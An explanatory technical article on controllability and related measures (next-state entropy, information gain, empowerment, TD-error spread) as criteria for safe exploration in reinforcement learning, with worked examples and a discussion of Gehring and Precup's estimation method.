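# Controllability as a safety criterion in reinforcement learning: avoiding states where the effects of actions are hard to predict

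## What the criterion says and where it came from

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. This works well in a simulator, where a crash does no damage, but much less well on a real helicopter. *Smart Exploration in Reinforcement Learning using Absolute Temporal Difference Errors* (Gehring and Precup, 2013) proposes that an agent that has to stay safe should seek out states where the effects of its actions are easy to predict. The paper calls these states controllable and measures controllability by how far off the agent's own value predictions tend to be.

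The rule is attractive because the agent already computes its prediction errors, so building a safety signal from them requires almost no extra computation. It also requires no list of dangerous states. However, the rule does not steer the agent away from outcomes that are bad but predictable.

### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

The standard model of the agent's situation is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward, which is a number the agent receives after every step. "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. The agent chooses actions according to its policy, written π, which gives the probability of each action in each state.

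The agent tries to get a high return, which is the sum of all future rewards, with later rewards counting for less. If the discount factor γ is 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 10 now, 9 one step later and 8.1 two steps later. The action value Q(s, a) is the average return the agent would get if it took action a in state s and followed its policy from then on. If the agent knew the action values of the best policy, it could just pick the action with the highest value in each state. It does not know them, so it starts with guesses and corrects them.

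The correction relies on the temporal-difference error (TD error, δ): the reward just received plus the discounted value estimate of what follows, minus the previous estimate. In symbols,

δ = r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a),

where r is the reward and s′ and a′ are the next state and action. The agent then adds a fraction of δ to its old estimate. That fraction, α, is the learning rate.

Suppose a delivery robot estimates the value of turning left at a junction as 10. It turns left, receives a reward of −1 for the time spent, and reaches a place where it estimates its next action is worth 20. With γ = 0.9, the updated target is −1 + 18 = 17. The TD error δ is therefore 7, and with α = 0.1 the estimate rises from 10 to 10.7. The next day, the same turn leads to a place where the next action is worth only 5. The target is now 3.5, δ is −7.2, and the estimate falls to 9.98. After two days the estimate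 has barely changed, although both predictions were off by about 7. Gehring and Precup based their criterion on this difference between the average TD error and its average size. As learning proceeds under a fixed policy, the average error goes to zero, but its average size does not unless the environment is deterministic.

Two learning algorithms, Sarsa and Q-learning, recur in this literature. Sarsa computes δ using the action the agent takes next, so it learns the value of the policy in use, including the effects of exploratory mistakes. Q-learning computes δ using the action with the highest estimated value in the next state, whatever the agent does next, so it directly estimates the value of the optimal policy.

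### Why exploration is dangerous

To improve its estimates, the agent has to try actions whose value it does not yet know. In a common method called ε-greedy, the agent usually takes the action it estimates to be best, but with a small probability ε it takes a random one. Suppose every state offers four actions, one of them fatal, and ε is 0.1. Even an agent that already knows which actions are good has a 2.5% chance of taking the fatal one at each step, so its chance of surviving 100 steps is about 8%.

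In a simulator this hardly matters, since the run ends and another begins. *Risk-Directed Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Law, 2005) describes ordinary training as learning over many reincarnations of the agent and adds that outside the simulator "reincarnation is rarely an option". Its examples are robots on unexplored planets and programs that recommend medical treatment. The paper observes that the usual exploration methods sample the environment efficiently but do not account for the risk of the actions they try.

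The agent also can't easily work out which action caused a crash. Gehring and Precup make this point about helicopter control. If the agent flies perfectly until one bad last move, the update also penalizes the good moves before it. If it flies badly, gets into an unstable state and crashes despite making the best possible recovery, the update penalizes the recovery.

### Optimism and caution

The best-understood approach to exploration, optimism in the face of uncertainty, instead draws the agent toward the unknown by treating it as if it were very rewarding. An algorithm called R-max, for instance, sorts states into known and unknown and assigns the unknown ones the highest possible value. The agent then visits them and learns whether they are as good as assumed, and there are mathematical bounds on how much experience this takes. This works very well in a maze, but García and Fernández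 (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that R-max on its own may be unsafe because it encourages the agent to explore unknown areas.

Gehring and Precup reversed the preference, only partly for safety. They argued that repeatedly visiting states where rewards or transitions are highly random is wasteful, because more data will not improve the estimates much and the noise may even slow learning elsewhere. They also thought the agent in their helicopter task could put off a risky action, because many different sequences of actions lead to the same state and it would probably get another chance to try the action.

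This argument treats two sources of uncertainty as one, though they call for different treatment. Environment noise, or aleatoric uncertainty, is randomness in outcomes that no amount of data removes, like the roll of a fair die. Ignorance, or epistemic uncertainty, comes from having too little data, like not knowing what lies behind a door the agent has never opened. García and Fernández make much the same distinction between the inherent uncertainty of a system and uncertainty about its parameters. Optimism makes good sense as a response to ignorance, because visiting a state provides the missing data, but it makes little sense as a response to environment noise.

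TD errors do not distinguish randomness in the environment from poor value estimates. Early in training, they can be large even in predictable states because the value estimates there are still poor. As the estimates improve, that part of the error shrinks until only the variation due to the environment is left. A cautious agent therefore avoids unfamiliar states as well as noisy ones at first, and moves outward as states become familiar. Gehring and Precup consider this an advantage in an unforgiving task, since an agent that survives longer has more opportunities to learn. They concede that caution can slow learning and keep the agent away from the best policy. These drawbacks are hard to avoid because the agent can often learn that an unfamiliar region is harmless only by going there.

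### Predictability, influence and recoverability

A car on a winter day shows why "safe" and "predictable" can come apart.

On a dry road, a given turn of the wheel produces nearly the same arc every time. The driver's situation therefore has high predictability, meaning that the outcome of a given action in a given state falls within a narrow range. The driver also has influence, meaning that the choice of action changes what happens next, because steering left takes the car somewhere quite different from steering right. Researchers can express influence in bits, as the amount of information the action provides about the next state. If a deer steps out, the driver has room to brake, so the situation also has recoverability, meaning that some sequence of actions still keeps the car out of trouble.

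Then the car reaches a patch of ice. The same turn of the wheel may now cause a slight drift, a spin or nothing at all, so predictability has fallen sharply, and the driver has less influence over the car, though still some. But if the road is wide and the car is moving slowly, the driver can let it roll to a stop, so recoverability is intact.

Now suppose the car is already sliding down a steep icy street towards a wall with its wheels locked. Predictability is high again, since the car will clearly hit the wall, but the driver has almost no influence and can no longer recover. An agent that judged its safety by predictability alone would rate this slide as safer than driving on ice.

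García and Fernández reproduce a similar example that Geibel and Wysotzki published in 2005. An agent moves on a grid where reaching a goal cell earns a reward of 1 and every other step earns 0. Some cells are error states, and entering one ends the run with a reward of 0. With probability 0.21, the agent slips in an unintended direction. A policy that heads for the error states as fast as possible has no higher variance in its return than one that heads for the goals. The example concerns the variance of the return, but TD errors would probably be little better as a measure of danger. An agent that reliably enters error states gets almost no reward and learns to predict almost none, so its TD errors would usually be small.

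### From measuring randomness to avoiding it

The idea was developed at McGill University in Montreal, and Doina Precup was a co-author or thesis supervisor at every step. The early work mainly concerned how difficult environments are to learn in, and safety was a minor consideration. In *Characterizing Markov Decision Processes*, Ratitch and Precup (2002) proposed numerical attributes of decision processes, most of them measures of randomness, and found that two had a statistically significant effect on how well agents learned. A year later, in *Using MDP Characteristics to Guide Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Ratitch and Precup (2003) used such attributes to guide which actions an agent chooses as it explores.

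Ratitch's doctoral thesis, *On Characteristics of Markov Decision Processes and Reinforcement Learning in Large Domains* (2005), gives the fuller account. It uses two attributes that are relevant here. State transition entropy measures how widely the possible next states spread after a given action, so it concerns predictability. Controllability measures influence, meaning how much knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the next state. Gehring and Precup later gave "controllability" a different meaning, which García and Fernández follow, so anyone comparing the papers could easily confuse the two.

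Ratitch's exploration method also sent the agent *towards* unpredictable actions. A high-entropy action leads to many different states, so favouring it spreads the agent's experience more evenly. Its value may also be noisy and so need more samples to estimate well. Both reasons make sense for an agent that only needs to learn quickly.

Law's master's thesis, dated February 2005 like Ratitch's, drew the opposite practical conclusion from entropy. Law treated entropy as a component of risk, alongside a low expected immediate reward. An action with one certain gain carries no risk, while an action with many possible outcomes is risky because its effects are harder to foresee. A risk-averse agent therefore avoids the actions that Ratitch's agent would seek out. Entropy alone does not determine which approach is right. Gehring and Precup make a similar point about their own measure, which can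 be used to encourage or discourage visits to less controllable states, depending on the tolerance for risk.

Both theses relied on transition probabilities, which the agent either knows in advance or has to estimate. Gehring and Precup removed that requirement in 2013 by defining controllability as the negative of the expected absolute TD error, so its highest possible value is 0. The extra computation grows linearly with the number of features that describe a state, whereas the computation for the model-building methods they compared it with grows quadratically. This made the idea usable in large problems, but the measurement is less direct, since a TD error depends on rewards and value estimates as well as on where the agent ends up.

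In the 2013 work, controllability affected only which action the agent picked while it learned. *Safe Option-Critic* (Jain, Khetarpal and Precup, 2018) added it to the objective that training maximizes, so that the policy itself comes to favour low TD errors. The paper works with options, which are sub-policies that run for several steps until a stopping rule ends them. Going to the market, for example, would be an option made up of primitive actions such as single muscle twitches.

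### Its place within safe reinforcement learning

That step moved the criterion from one branch of safe reinforcement learning to the other, in the two-branch division used by García and Fernández's survey. Methods in the first branch change the objective. The agent might maximize its worst-case return, trade expected return against a measure of risk, or maximize return subject to a constraint. Methods in the second branch instead change how the agent explores, usually with outside help such as demonstrations or a teacher's advice. The second branch includes a small category, risk-directed exploration, in which a measure of risk guides the choice of actions. The survey lists only two works in this category, Law's and Gehring and Precup's. Safe Option-Critic, which came three years after the survey, belongs with the methods that change the objective.

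Because the objective stays intact, the agent learns its ordinary action values separately from the risk estimate, and the user can recover them later by switching the caution off. The main drawback García and Fernández name is that the agent must also learn the risk estimate, which gives little protection until it has been learned. They also note that controllability biases exploration but sets no limit that the agent must respect, and that turning it into a constraint would produce a different algorithm with different results.

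Since then, the field has focused mostly on constraints. In *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026) restate the 2015 division and then concentrate on the constrained branch, which they describe as the prevalent formalism of recent years. A constrained MDP adds one or more cost functions to the usual reward. A cost might be 1 whenever the agent enters an unsafe state and 0 otherwise, and the task is to maximize expected return while keeping the expected total cost below a stated limit. *SGPC* (2026), a paper on making such training more stable, starts from this formulation. The safety chapter of the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers constrained MDPs, cost budgets and shields (filters that block unsafe actions), but none of its section headings mentions risk-directed exploration.

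To use a constrained MDP, someone must define what counts as a cost and how much of it is acceptable. Controllability requires neither, which is useful when nobody can list the dangers in advance, but it does require a weight, ω, that sets how much controllability counts against expected return. Constrained methods often use a weight as well, a multiplier on the cost. But as Kushwaha and colleagues explain, training raises that multiplier when the cost exceeds the limit and lowers it when the cost is below the limit. Gehring and Precup kept ω fixed in their experiments and suggested lowering it over time where safety is not critical. Without a limit to check against, the agent's experience cannot show whether ω is high enough.

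## Choosing what to measure

The designer has to choose which quantity ω multiplies before setting its value. Gehring and Precup chose the size of the TD errors. An action could also count as predictable if it has few possible outcomes, and a state could count as controllable if the choice of action makes a difference there. A situation can have one of these properties and lack another, as it did when the car was sliding towards the wall, so the choice of measure determines which dangers the agent avoids.

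A small example makes the differences easier to see. An agent has two actions, left and right, and can end up in one of two places, x and y. The value of x is 10 higher than the value of y. The discount factor is 1, the agent's value estimates are already correct, and moving earns no reward unless stated otherwise. The agent may find itself in any of four states:

- A reliable junction, where left always leads to x and right always leads to y.
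- A slippery junction, where left should lead to x and right to y, but 10% of the time the agent slips and ends up in the other place.
- A fall. The agent has gone over a ledge, and both actions lead to x.
- A noisy payout, where left always leads to x and right to y, but every move also brings a reward of +5 or −5 with equal probability.

### Next-state entropy

Entropy measures how uncertain an outcome is. A certain outcome has an entropy of 0 bits, a fair coin toss 1 bit, and a draw from eight equally likely outcomes 3 bits. For a given state s and action a, the entropy of the next state S′ is

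H(S′|s, a) = −Σ P(s′|s, a) log₂ P(s′|s, a),

where the sum runs over all possible next states. This is the state transition entropy in Ratitch's thesis. An agent that minimizes it prefers actions with few likely outcomes. At the slippery junction, either action has an entropy of 0.469 bits. In the other three states, including the fall, each action has only one possible destination, so the entropy is 0.

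Entropy does not depend on rewards or value estimates. Ratitch chose attributes that do not require value estimates because the environment's characteristics stay the same while those estimates keep changing. If the goal changes but the environment does not, the agent can reuse its old entropy estimates. These estimates can also help determine whether a large prediction error comes from environment noise or from poor value estimates.

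The main weakness of entropy is that it ignores how different the outcomes are. Suppose a robot records its position in squares one centimetre wide, and a step on gravel leaves it in any of 16 neighbouring squares with equal probability. That step has an entropy of 4 bits. A step along a cliff edge that sends the robot over the edge 10% of the time, and otherwise leaves it in one particular square, has an entropy of 0.469 bits. An agent that minimizes entropy would walk along the cliff. If the robot recorded its position in larger squares, the entropy of the gravel step might drop to 0, even though the gravel would be just as slippery.

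### Information gain

One way to measure influence is to compare how uncertain the next state is before and after an observer learns which action the agent takes:

I(S′; A|s) = H(S′|s) − H(S′|s, A).

The first term on the right is the uncertainty that remains if the observer knows only how often the agent takes each action. The second is the next-state entropy from the previous section, averaged over the actions, and the information gain is the first term minus the second.

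If the agent at the reliable junction goes left half the time, an observer starts with 1 bit of uncertainty about its next state. Knowing the action removes all of that uncertainty, so the influence is 1 bit. At the slippery junction the observer also starts with 1 bit of uncertainty, but 0.469 bits remain after the action is known, so the influence is 0.531 bits. In the fall the agent will reach x whatever it does, so there is no uncertainty to remove and the influence is 0. The noisy payout has 1 bit of influence, like the reliable junction, because the reward is not part of the next state.

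These figures assume that the agent takes both actions equally often. If it went left 99% of the time at the reliable junction, the information gain would fall to 0.08 bits, even though the agent could still turn right whenever it wanted. When someone computes information gain from the agent's own policy, the result therefore partly reflects the agent's habits. Ratitch avoided this by assuming that all actions are equally likely. The thesis then divides the information gain by the initial uncertainty:

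[H(S′|s) − H(S′|s, A)] / H(S′|s).

Ratitch calls this ratio controllability, but the name "normalized influence" avoids confusion with Gehring and Precup's measure. The ratio is 1 if each action has only one possible outcome and at least two actions have different outcomes. If all actions are certain to lead to the same state, the formula would divide zero by zero, so Ratitch sets the value to 0.

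One of Ratitch's test environments shows typical values. It is a grid on which the agent can try to move one or two cells in any of four directions. A one-cell move fails 10% of the time, and a two-cell move falls short 30% of the time. In an open cell, the next state has about 3.48 bits of uncertainty before the action is known and 0.91 bits afterwards. Knowing the action therefore removes about 74% of the uncertainty (Ratitch reports 0.73). Beside an obstacle, the value drops to 0.67.

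Influence is measured for states, but the agent has to choose between actions, so Ratitch also defined a forward version. It is the average normalized influence of the states an action may lead to. An agent can use it to compare actions by how much control it can expect to have in the next state.

Loxley and Sommer (2025), in *Learning controllable dynamics through informative exploration*, use a similarly named quantity, predicted information gain, to decide which regions an agent should explore next when it has no model of its environment. Predicted information gain measures how much the agent would learn, whereas the information gain defined above can stay high after the agent has nothing left to learn.

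### Separating noise from influence

Rearranging the definition of information gain gives a useful identity:

H(S′|s) = H(S′|s, A) + I(S′; A|s).

The uncertainty about where a policy will take the agent next is the sum of environment noise and the agent's influence. In 2021, Baram, Tennenholtz and Mannor, in *Action Redundancy in Reinforcement Learning*, derived a version of this identity for single actions. They were interested in exploration. Many learning algorithms reward the agent for choosing its actions at random, which works poorly when several actions do the same thing. If two of three actions lead to the same place, an agent that chooses evenly among them goes to that place two thirds of the time. Baram and colleagues proposed rewarding uncertainty about the next state instead, and showed that the contribution of an action a is

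H(S′|s, a) + D_KL(P(·|s, a) ‖ P(·|s, π)).

The second term is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. It compares the outcomes of this action with the outcomes the policy π produces on average. An action that leads where the agent would probably have gone anyway gets a low score, so the paper calls this term action redundancy. Its average over the actions the policy takes equals the information gain.

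The split matters for safety because the total can be misleading. The reliable junction and the slippery junction both have a total next-state entropy of 1 bit, while the fall has 0, so penalizing the total would push the agent away from both junctions and towards the fall. A designer therefore needs to treat the two parts separately, penalizing the noise and, if desired, rewarding influence. Baram and colleagues similarly regard the noise term as attractive for pure exploration but undesirable for control, and their algorithms use only the other term.

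They also found that influence can be estimated by guessing which action the agent took, given the states before and after. This is usually much easier than predicting the next state in full, which can be very difficult when the state is, for instance, a camera image. Suppose the agent went left at the slippery junction and arrived at x. The probability that it went left was 0.5 before the result was known and is 0.9 afterwards, and the base-2 logarithm of the ratio is 0.848 bits. If the agent slipped and arrived at y, the probability of left drops to 0.1, and the logarithm is −2.322 bits. Weighting these by 0.9 and 0.1 and adding them gives 0.531 bits, the same influence as before. In the fall, knowing the result doesn't change the probability of any action, so the estimate is 0.

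Baram and colleagues tested this in a grid of four rooms. The agent had to reach the opposite corner and had many identical copies of the action "right". As the number of copies grew, a standard algorithm that rewards random action choice stopped reaching the goal, and the version corrected for redundancy did better. The task contained no particular danger, so the experiment is stronger evidence for the estimation method than for any claim about safety.

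*An information-theoretic approach to curiosity-driven reinforcement learning* (Still and Precup) uses predictive information, which measures how much the current state and action together help predict the next state. It equals the entropy of the next state across everything the agent experiences, minus the average uncertainty that remains once the current state and action are known. An agent that maximizes it therefore favors actions with predictable effects but also visits varied states.

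Still and Precup's example has two states. In the reliable state, the agent can choose to stay or switch. In the unreliable state, a coin toss decides where it goes next, whatever it does. An agent that only minimized noise would stay in the reliable state forever. The policy that maximizes predictive information stays there only three times out of four, so the agent spends a third of its time in the unreliable state. Still and Precup count this as a success because a curious agent should not leave part of its world unexplored. In a safety-critical task, the time spent in the unreliable state would be a reason to choose a different measure.

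### Empowerment

Information gain looks only one step ahead, but many actions take longer to have an effect. Empowerment, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005, extends the idea to sequences of actions. It is the largest amount of information that a sequence of n actions can carry about the state n steps later:

Eₙ(s) = max I(A₁, …, Aₙ; Sₙ | s),

where Sₙ is the state after n steps and the maximum is over all ways of distributing probability among the action sequences. Engineers know this maximum as channel capacity, the most information a noisy telephone line can carry. Here the agent's actions are the message and the later state is what comes out at the other end.

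If nothing is random, n-step empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states the agent could be in after n steps. A robot on an open grid that can stay put or move one cell in any of four directions could be in 13 cells after two steps, which is 3.7 bits. At the end of a narrow corridor, it could be in only three, which is 1.6 bits.

Empowerment's maximum over action probabilities matters, as does its longer horizon. Suppose an agent has 256 actions, of which 255 lead to a crash and one leads to safety. If all actions are equally likely, the information gain is only about 0.04 bits, because the agent will almost certainly crash. Ratitch's normalized influence is 1, because knowing the action removes all of the small uncertainty about the outcome. One-step empowerment is 1 bit, because an agent that knew which action was safe could choose freely between the two outcomes. Early in training,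 when the agent does not know this, information gain is the best indicator of the danger. For a well-trained agent, empowerment is more informative. In the four-state example, one-step empowerment and information gain are equal, because choosing both actions equally often already gives the maximum.

Empowerment resembles controllability in control engineering, where a system is controllable if some sequence of inputs can take it from any state to any other in a finite time. For example, suppose a cart moves along a track, and at each step its velocity is added to its position and the driver's push is added to its velocity. A single push changes the velocity but doesn't affect where the cart will be one step later. Two pushes can produce any combination of position and velocity if they can be as strong as necessary, so the cart is controllable, but looking only one step ahead would not show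 this.

Both concepts concern where a sequence of actions can take the system, and neither involves a reward. The engineers' test usually gives a yes or no for the whole system, and in its basic form it ignores noise and limits on the strength of the inputs. Empowerment gives each state its own number, which falls as noise increases. Gehring and Precup's controllability has little in common with either, since an agent in free fall can have the highest possible score.

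### The spread of TD errors

Gehring and Precup's measure is C(s, a) = −E[|δ|], where δ is the TD error. At the slippery junction, x is worth 10 more than y, and going left reaches x nine times out of ten, so going left is worth 9 more than being at y. Reaching x is 1 better than predicted and slipping to y is 9 worse, so the mean absolute TD error is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 9 = 1.8. Going right gives the same figure. At the noisy payout, every prediction is off by 5. At the reliable junction and in the fall, the predictions are exactly right.

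| State | Next-state entropy (bits) | Information gain (bits) | Normalized influence | Mean absolute TD error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable junction | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Slippery junction | 0.469 | 0.531 | 0.531 | 1.8 |
| Fall | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Noisy payout | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

An agent that minimized entropy would avoid only the slippery junction, while one that minimized TD errors would avoid the noisy payout most and would choose the fall over the slippery junction. Only the two influence measures rank the fall last. The fall in this example ends in x, the better of the two places, but every number in its row would be the same if it ended in y.

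An important advantage of TD errors over entropy is that they reflect the stakes. With a 10% chance of slipping, the mean absolute TD error is 0.18 times the difference in value between x and y. If the difference is 100, the error is 18. If x and y are equally good, the error is 0, and the agent has no reason to avoid the slip. The robot choosing between gravel and the cliff edge would have small TD errors on the gravel and large ones at the cliff, provided that going over the edge loses it a lot of reward. That condition is demanding, because the reward function has to account for the harm. If y is a place where the robot knocks over a child, and the reward function's designer did not think of that, a slip into y produces no TD error. Entropy would at least reflect the robot's uncertainty about where it will end up.

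The noisy payout shows the opposite problem, and something like it appears in Gehring and Precup's grid world. They call some patches of the grid slippery, but the agent's moves there are deterministic. Only the reward varies, between −12 and 10, with an average of −1. An ordinary step also gives a reward of −1, so crossing a patch is no worse on average. The agent has good reason to avoid these patches if −12 represents damage to the robot, but not if the variation comes from a faulty reward sensor.

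A less obvious difficulty arises when the agent learns with Sarsa, which computes δ from the agent's actual next action. Ratitch points out that a state where the agent has a lot of influence can make value samples noisier one step earlier, because exploratory actions there lead to places with very different values. Suppose one corridor leads to the reliable junction and another leads to a fall that ends in y. At the junction the agent usually goes left, but 10% of the time it explores and goes right. The corridor to the junction is then worth 9 more than the corridor to the fall, but its mean absolute TD error is 1.8, while the other corridor's is 0. If the agent adds ω times controllability to each value, it will choose the fall whenever ω is greater than 5. In effect, it avoids the junction because its actions there make a difference. Q-learning avoids this problem because it computes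 δ from the best available action at the junction.

### What happened when agents sought entropy and influence

Definitions alone don't show how these measures affect learning. Ratitch's thesis has the most detailed evidence. It tests the exploration method that Ratitch and Precup published in 2003, in which the agent, when exploring, favours actions with high next-state entropy, high forward influence, or both.

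Ratitch first tested the bonuses in ten randomly generated environments, each with 625 states and three actions, split into a less noisy and a noisier group. Combined with ε-greedy exploration, the bonuses improved the learned policies in both groups at nearly every exploration rate. The exception was the noisier group at ε = 0.1, where the entropy bonus made the results worse. Ratitch attributes this to the agent seeking out noisy actions without exploring often enough to average out the noise. The entropy bonus helped more in the less noisy environments, and the influence bonus in the noisier ones, where states that give the agent much control are rare and worth finding. Using both bonuses usually brought no further improvement.

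Ratitch then tested the method on 30 grid worlds with walls and slippery patches. These patches covered 15% to 65% of the cells, and the agent lost 2 points for slipping. Both bonuses again led to faster learning. They also worked when the agent had to estimate entropy and influence along the way, although learning was slightly slower at first.

These results are weak evidence about safety, because Ratitch scored the policy the agent would follow if it stopped exploring and did not count the penalties it collected while learning. Leaving out the penalties matters most for the entropy bonus, since only the two-cell moves could cause a slip on the slippery floor, and those moves also had the most varied outcomes. A cautious agent would reverse the sign of the entropy bonus and lose whatever that bonus contributed to learning, but it could keep the influence bonus. In noisy environments, seeking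 states where its actions affected the outcome helped the agent learn, and the same preference would steer it away from falls and skids.

The thesis also gives some idea of how much noise matters for learning in general. Ratitch tested four levels of noise, including none, on a standard task in which an underpowered car has to climb a hill. More noise led to worse policies, and the effect was statistically significant, but the noise level accounted for only about 12% of the variation in the best results.

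Ratitch defined three further attributes, all concerning immediate rewards. One is their variance, which would be 25 at the noisy payout and 0 in the other three states. Another measures how much the average reward differs between actions, which is 0 in all four states. The last, the risk factor, is the probability that a random action will bring a reward well below the state's average. The user decides how far below counts, and with a tolerance of 4, the risk factor at the noisy payout is 0.5. Of the five attributes, the risk factor is the most directly intended for safety. Ratitch called it short-sighted, because a low reward now need not mean a low return, and left testing it to future work.

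### Matching the measure to the danger

Next-state entropy is the most suitable measure when the main danger is that the agent moves unreliably and the reward function may not cover everything it could bump into, as with a warehouse robot that has worn wheels. The designer should choose a state description that treats outcomes as different only if the difference matters.

If the danger is that the agent will lose control, as in a fall or a skid, the designer needs a measure of the agent's influence. One-step information gain is enough when actions take effect immediately. For a heavy vehicle that takes several seconds to respond to the brakes, empowerment over a longer horizon is a better choice. Neither measure guarantees safety. A driver who can only choose which of eight walls to hit has 3 bits of influence but cannot avoid a crash, so the designer also needs to test whether the agent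 can still keep itself safe. An agent with a lot of influence can also endanger other people, which is an objection to rewarding influence without limit.

TD errors are best suited to dangers that the reward function already captures and that make the return erratic, such as a trading program's occasional large losses. Of these measures, only TD errors are easy to use when the state has thousands of features and nobody has a model of the environment.

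| Measure | What the agent needs | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Next-state entropy | A transition model, or counts of where each action has led | Many samples of each action in each state |
| Information gain | The same, plus a distribution over actions; or a model that guesses the action from its result | Samples gathered under the chosen action distribution, or a correction for the difference |
| Empowerment | A transition model that covers n steps | The number of action sequences grows exponentially with n |
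| Spread of TD errors | A value function and a policy | Almost no extra computation, but the estimates change whenever the values or the policy change |

Some measures can require far more computation than others. To compute the attributes for the random environments in advance, Ratitch simulated 500 transitions for every combination of state and action, or more than 900,000 transitions for an environment with only 625 states. Computing empowerment for an agent with four actions and a horizon of ten steps involves more than a million action sequences. Information gain is harder to measure if the agent does not normally act at random. Ratitch suggests using only the steps on which the agent explores, or waiting until it has tried every action in a state once and then processing the results together.

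Collecting these samples on a real robot can itself be dangerous. Collecting TD errors can be dangerous too, though this is less obvious because the agent appears to get them without extra work.

Someone who has no model of the environment and is unsure which danger matters most can reasonably use TD errors to guide the agent and estimate its influence separately, with a model that predicts each action from its result. The states to inspect first are those where the TD errors are close to 0 and the predictions are no better than chance. Some of these states will be harmless, like a corridor where the agent can only go forward, but these two measures can't distinguish them from a fall.

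## Estimating controllability from temporal-difference errors

To estimate controllability from its TD errors, an agent needs to store one extra number for each state-action pair and make one extra update per step. Gehring and Precup define the controllability of action a in state s as C(s, a) = −E[|δ|], where δ is the TD error. The expectation assumes a fixed policy π and averages over everything that can vary after the action, including the reward, the next state and, if the agent learns with Sarsa, its next action.

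### The update, step by step

After every step, the agent corrects the estimate for the action it just took:

C(s, a) ← C(s, a) − α′(|δ| + C(s, a)).

This is a running average, in which each update moves the estimate a fraction α′ of the way towards −|δ|. The fraction α′ equals βα, where α is the learning rate for the action values and β is below 1. Gehring and Precup used β = 0.1.

The delivery robot from the first section had α = 0.1, so its α′ would be 0.01. On the first day it turned left and its TD error was 7. If C started at 0, it falls to 0 − 0.01 × (7 + 0) = −0.07. On the second day the TD error was −7.2, and C falls to −0.07 − 0.01 × (7.2 − 0.07) = −0.1413. If the errors stay close to 7 in size, C needs 69 visits to get halfway to the correct value of −7. During those visits the turn looks more predictable than it is, which is a serious problem when the robot has just started learning.

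The slow rate is deliberate, because Gehring and Precup wanted the values to settle first so that C would average less noisy errors.

### Using features instead of a table

A table with one entry per state-action pair is impossible for a helicopter, whose position and speed vary continuously. The agent instead describes each state by a list of numbers called features, φ(s), and keeps a list of weights w for each action. Its estimate of C is the sum of each feature times its weight, wᵀφ(s), and the update becomes

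w ← w − α′(|δ| + wᵀφ(s))φ(s).

Suppose a robot's features record whether it is on gravel and whether it is near a wall. For the action "forward", their weights are −2 and −1, so the estimate is −3 when the robot is on gravel near a wall. If it goes forward and the TD error has size 5, both weights fall by 0.01 × (5 − 3) = 0.02. This also lowers the estimate for "forward" everywhere else there is gravel, including places the robot has never visited.

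This kind of generalization can also produce impossible values. Suppose the TD errors average 5 in size on gravel alone and 2 on gravel near a wall. Weights of −5 for gravel and +3 for a nearby wall fit both cases exactly, but they give a smooth floor near a wall a controllability of +3, when the highest possible value is 0. A designer can prevent this by capping the estimate at 0, although the capped value is still a guess.

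Estimating controllability this way takes modest computation and memory. Gehring and Precup's helicopter agent used 4,608 features, so each controllability update changes at most 4,608 weights. A method that keeps a number for every pair of features would have to store about 21 million numbers.

### Absolute or squared errors

Statisticians usually measure spread by the variance, which averages squared deviations, or by its square root, the standard deviation. Gehring and Precup chose the absolute error because TD errors are very noisy, especially while the values and the policy are still changing, and a few extreme errors can dominate a variance estimate. Suppose 99 TD errors have size 1 and a sensor fault produces one of size 100. The mean absolute error rises from 1 to 1.99, while the root mean squared error rises from 1 to about 10.

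The mean absolute TD error, E|δ|, cannot exceed the root-mean-square error, √E[δ²], because the variance of |δ|, which is E[δ²] − (E|δ|)², cannot be negative. When the values are exact, the mean TD error is 0, so the root-mean-square error equals the standard deviation of δ.

The drawback is that the extreme error may come from a crash rather than a sensor fault. For example, two actions might both have exact value estimates. The first has a TD error of +2 or −2 with equal probability. The second nearly always goes slightly better than predicted, with a TD error of +1, but 1% of the time it causes an accident with a TD error of −99. The mean absolute errors are 2 and 1.98, so by that measure the second action is slightly more controllable. The mean squared errors are 4 and 99, which gives the ranking most people would want when accidents are rare and severe.

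However, rare accidents also make the squared error hard to estimate. After 100 tries of the second action, the typical error in the estimated variance is about as large as the variance itself, by the standard formula for the sampling error of a variance. The typical error in the estimated mean absolute error is about half the true value. There is also a 37% chance that the agent has not had the accident in those 100 tries, in which case neither estimate reflects it.

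Recent evidence suggests that extreme TD errors are common. In *Generalized Gaussian Temporal Difference Error for Uncertainty-aware Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) plotted the TD errors of a widely used deep learning agent on several control tasks. The errors were not normally distributed, and extreme values appeared to become more common later in training. Kim and colleagues point out that such heavy tails make variance estimates from small samples noisier. However, their plots pool errors from many state-action pairs. Pooling pairs whose errors vary by different amounts produces heavy tails even if the errors for each pair are normally distributed. The plots therefore support Gehring and Precup's worry about outliers but don't show how serious the problem is for a single state-action pair.

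Absolute errors also have the same units as the reward. If a designer multiplies all rewards by 10, Q and C both grow tenfold, and the controllability weight ω can stay the same. With squared errors, C would grow a hundredfold and ω would have to shrink. Jain and colleagues nevertheless used squared errors in *Safe Option-Critic*, defining C as −E[δ²].

### What the convergence argument covers

If the policy is fixed and the values are correct, the average of |δ| approaches its true expected value as data accumulate. In practice, the agent learns Q and C at the same time. Gehring and Precup state that this joint learning also converges, including with linear features. They omit the proof but describe it as analogous to one in *Fast Gradient-Descent Methods for Temporal-Difference Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Sutton, Maei and colleagues, 2009).

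Sutton and colleagues studied algorithms that learn a second set of weights, alongside the value weights, to predict the signed TD error from the features. The paper has two proofs. One is a two-time-scale argument, in which the ratio of the two learning rates shrinks to zero, so the faster process can eventually be treated as finished when analysing the slower one. The other keeps the ratio constant, combines both sets of weights into one vector, and analyses them as a single process.

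Gehring and Precup call their argument two-time-scale, but their β is constant and the steps they outline match the second proof. This is probably harmless, because the value update does not use C while the policy is fixed. The values therefore converge regardless of C, which then averages errors whose distribution has stopped changing. A more technical gap is that the second proof relies on the TD error being linear in the weights, and |δ| is not. The argument can probably be extended, but this needs a step that Gehring and Precup do not spell out.

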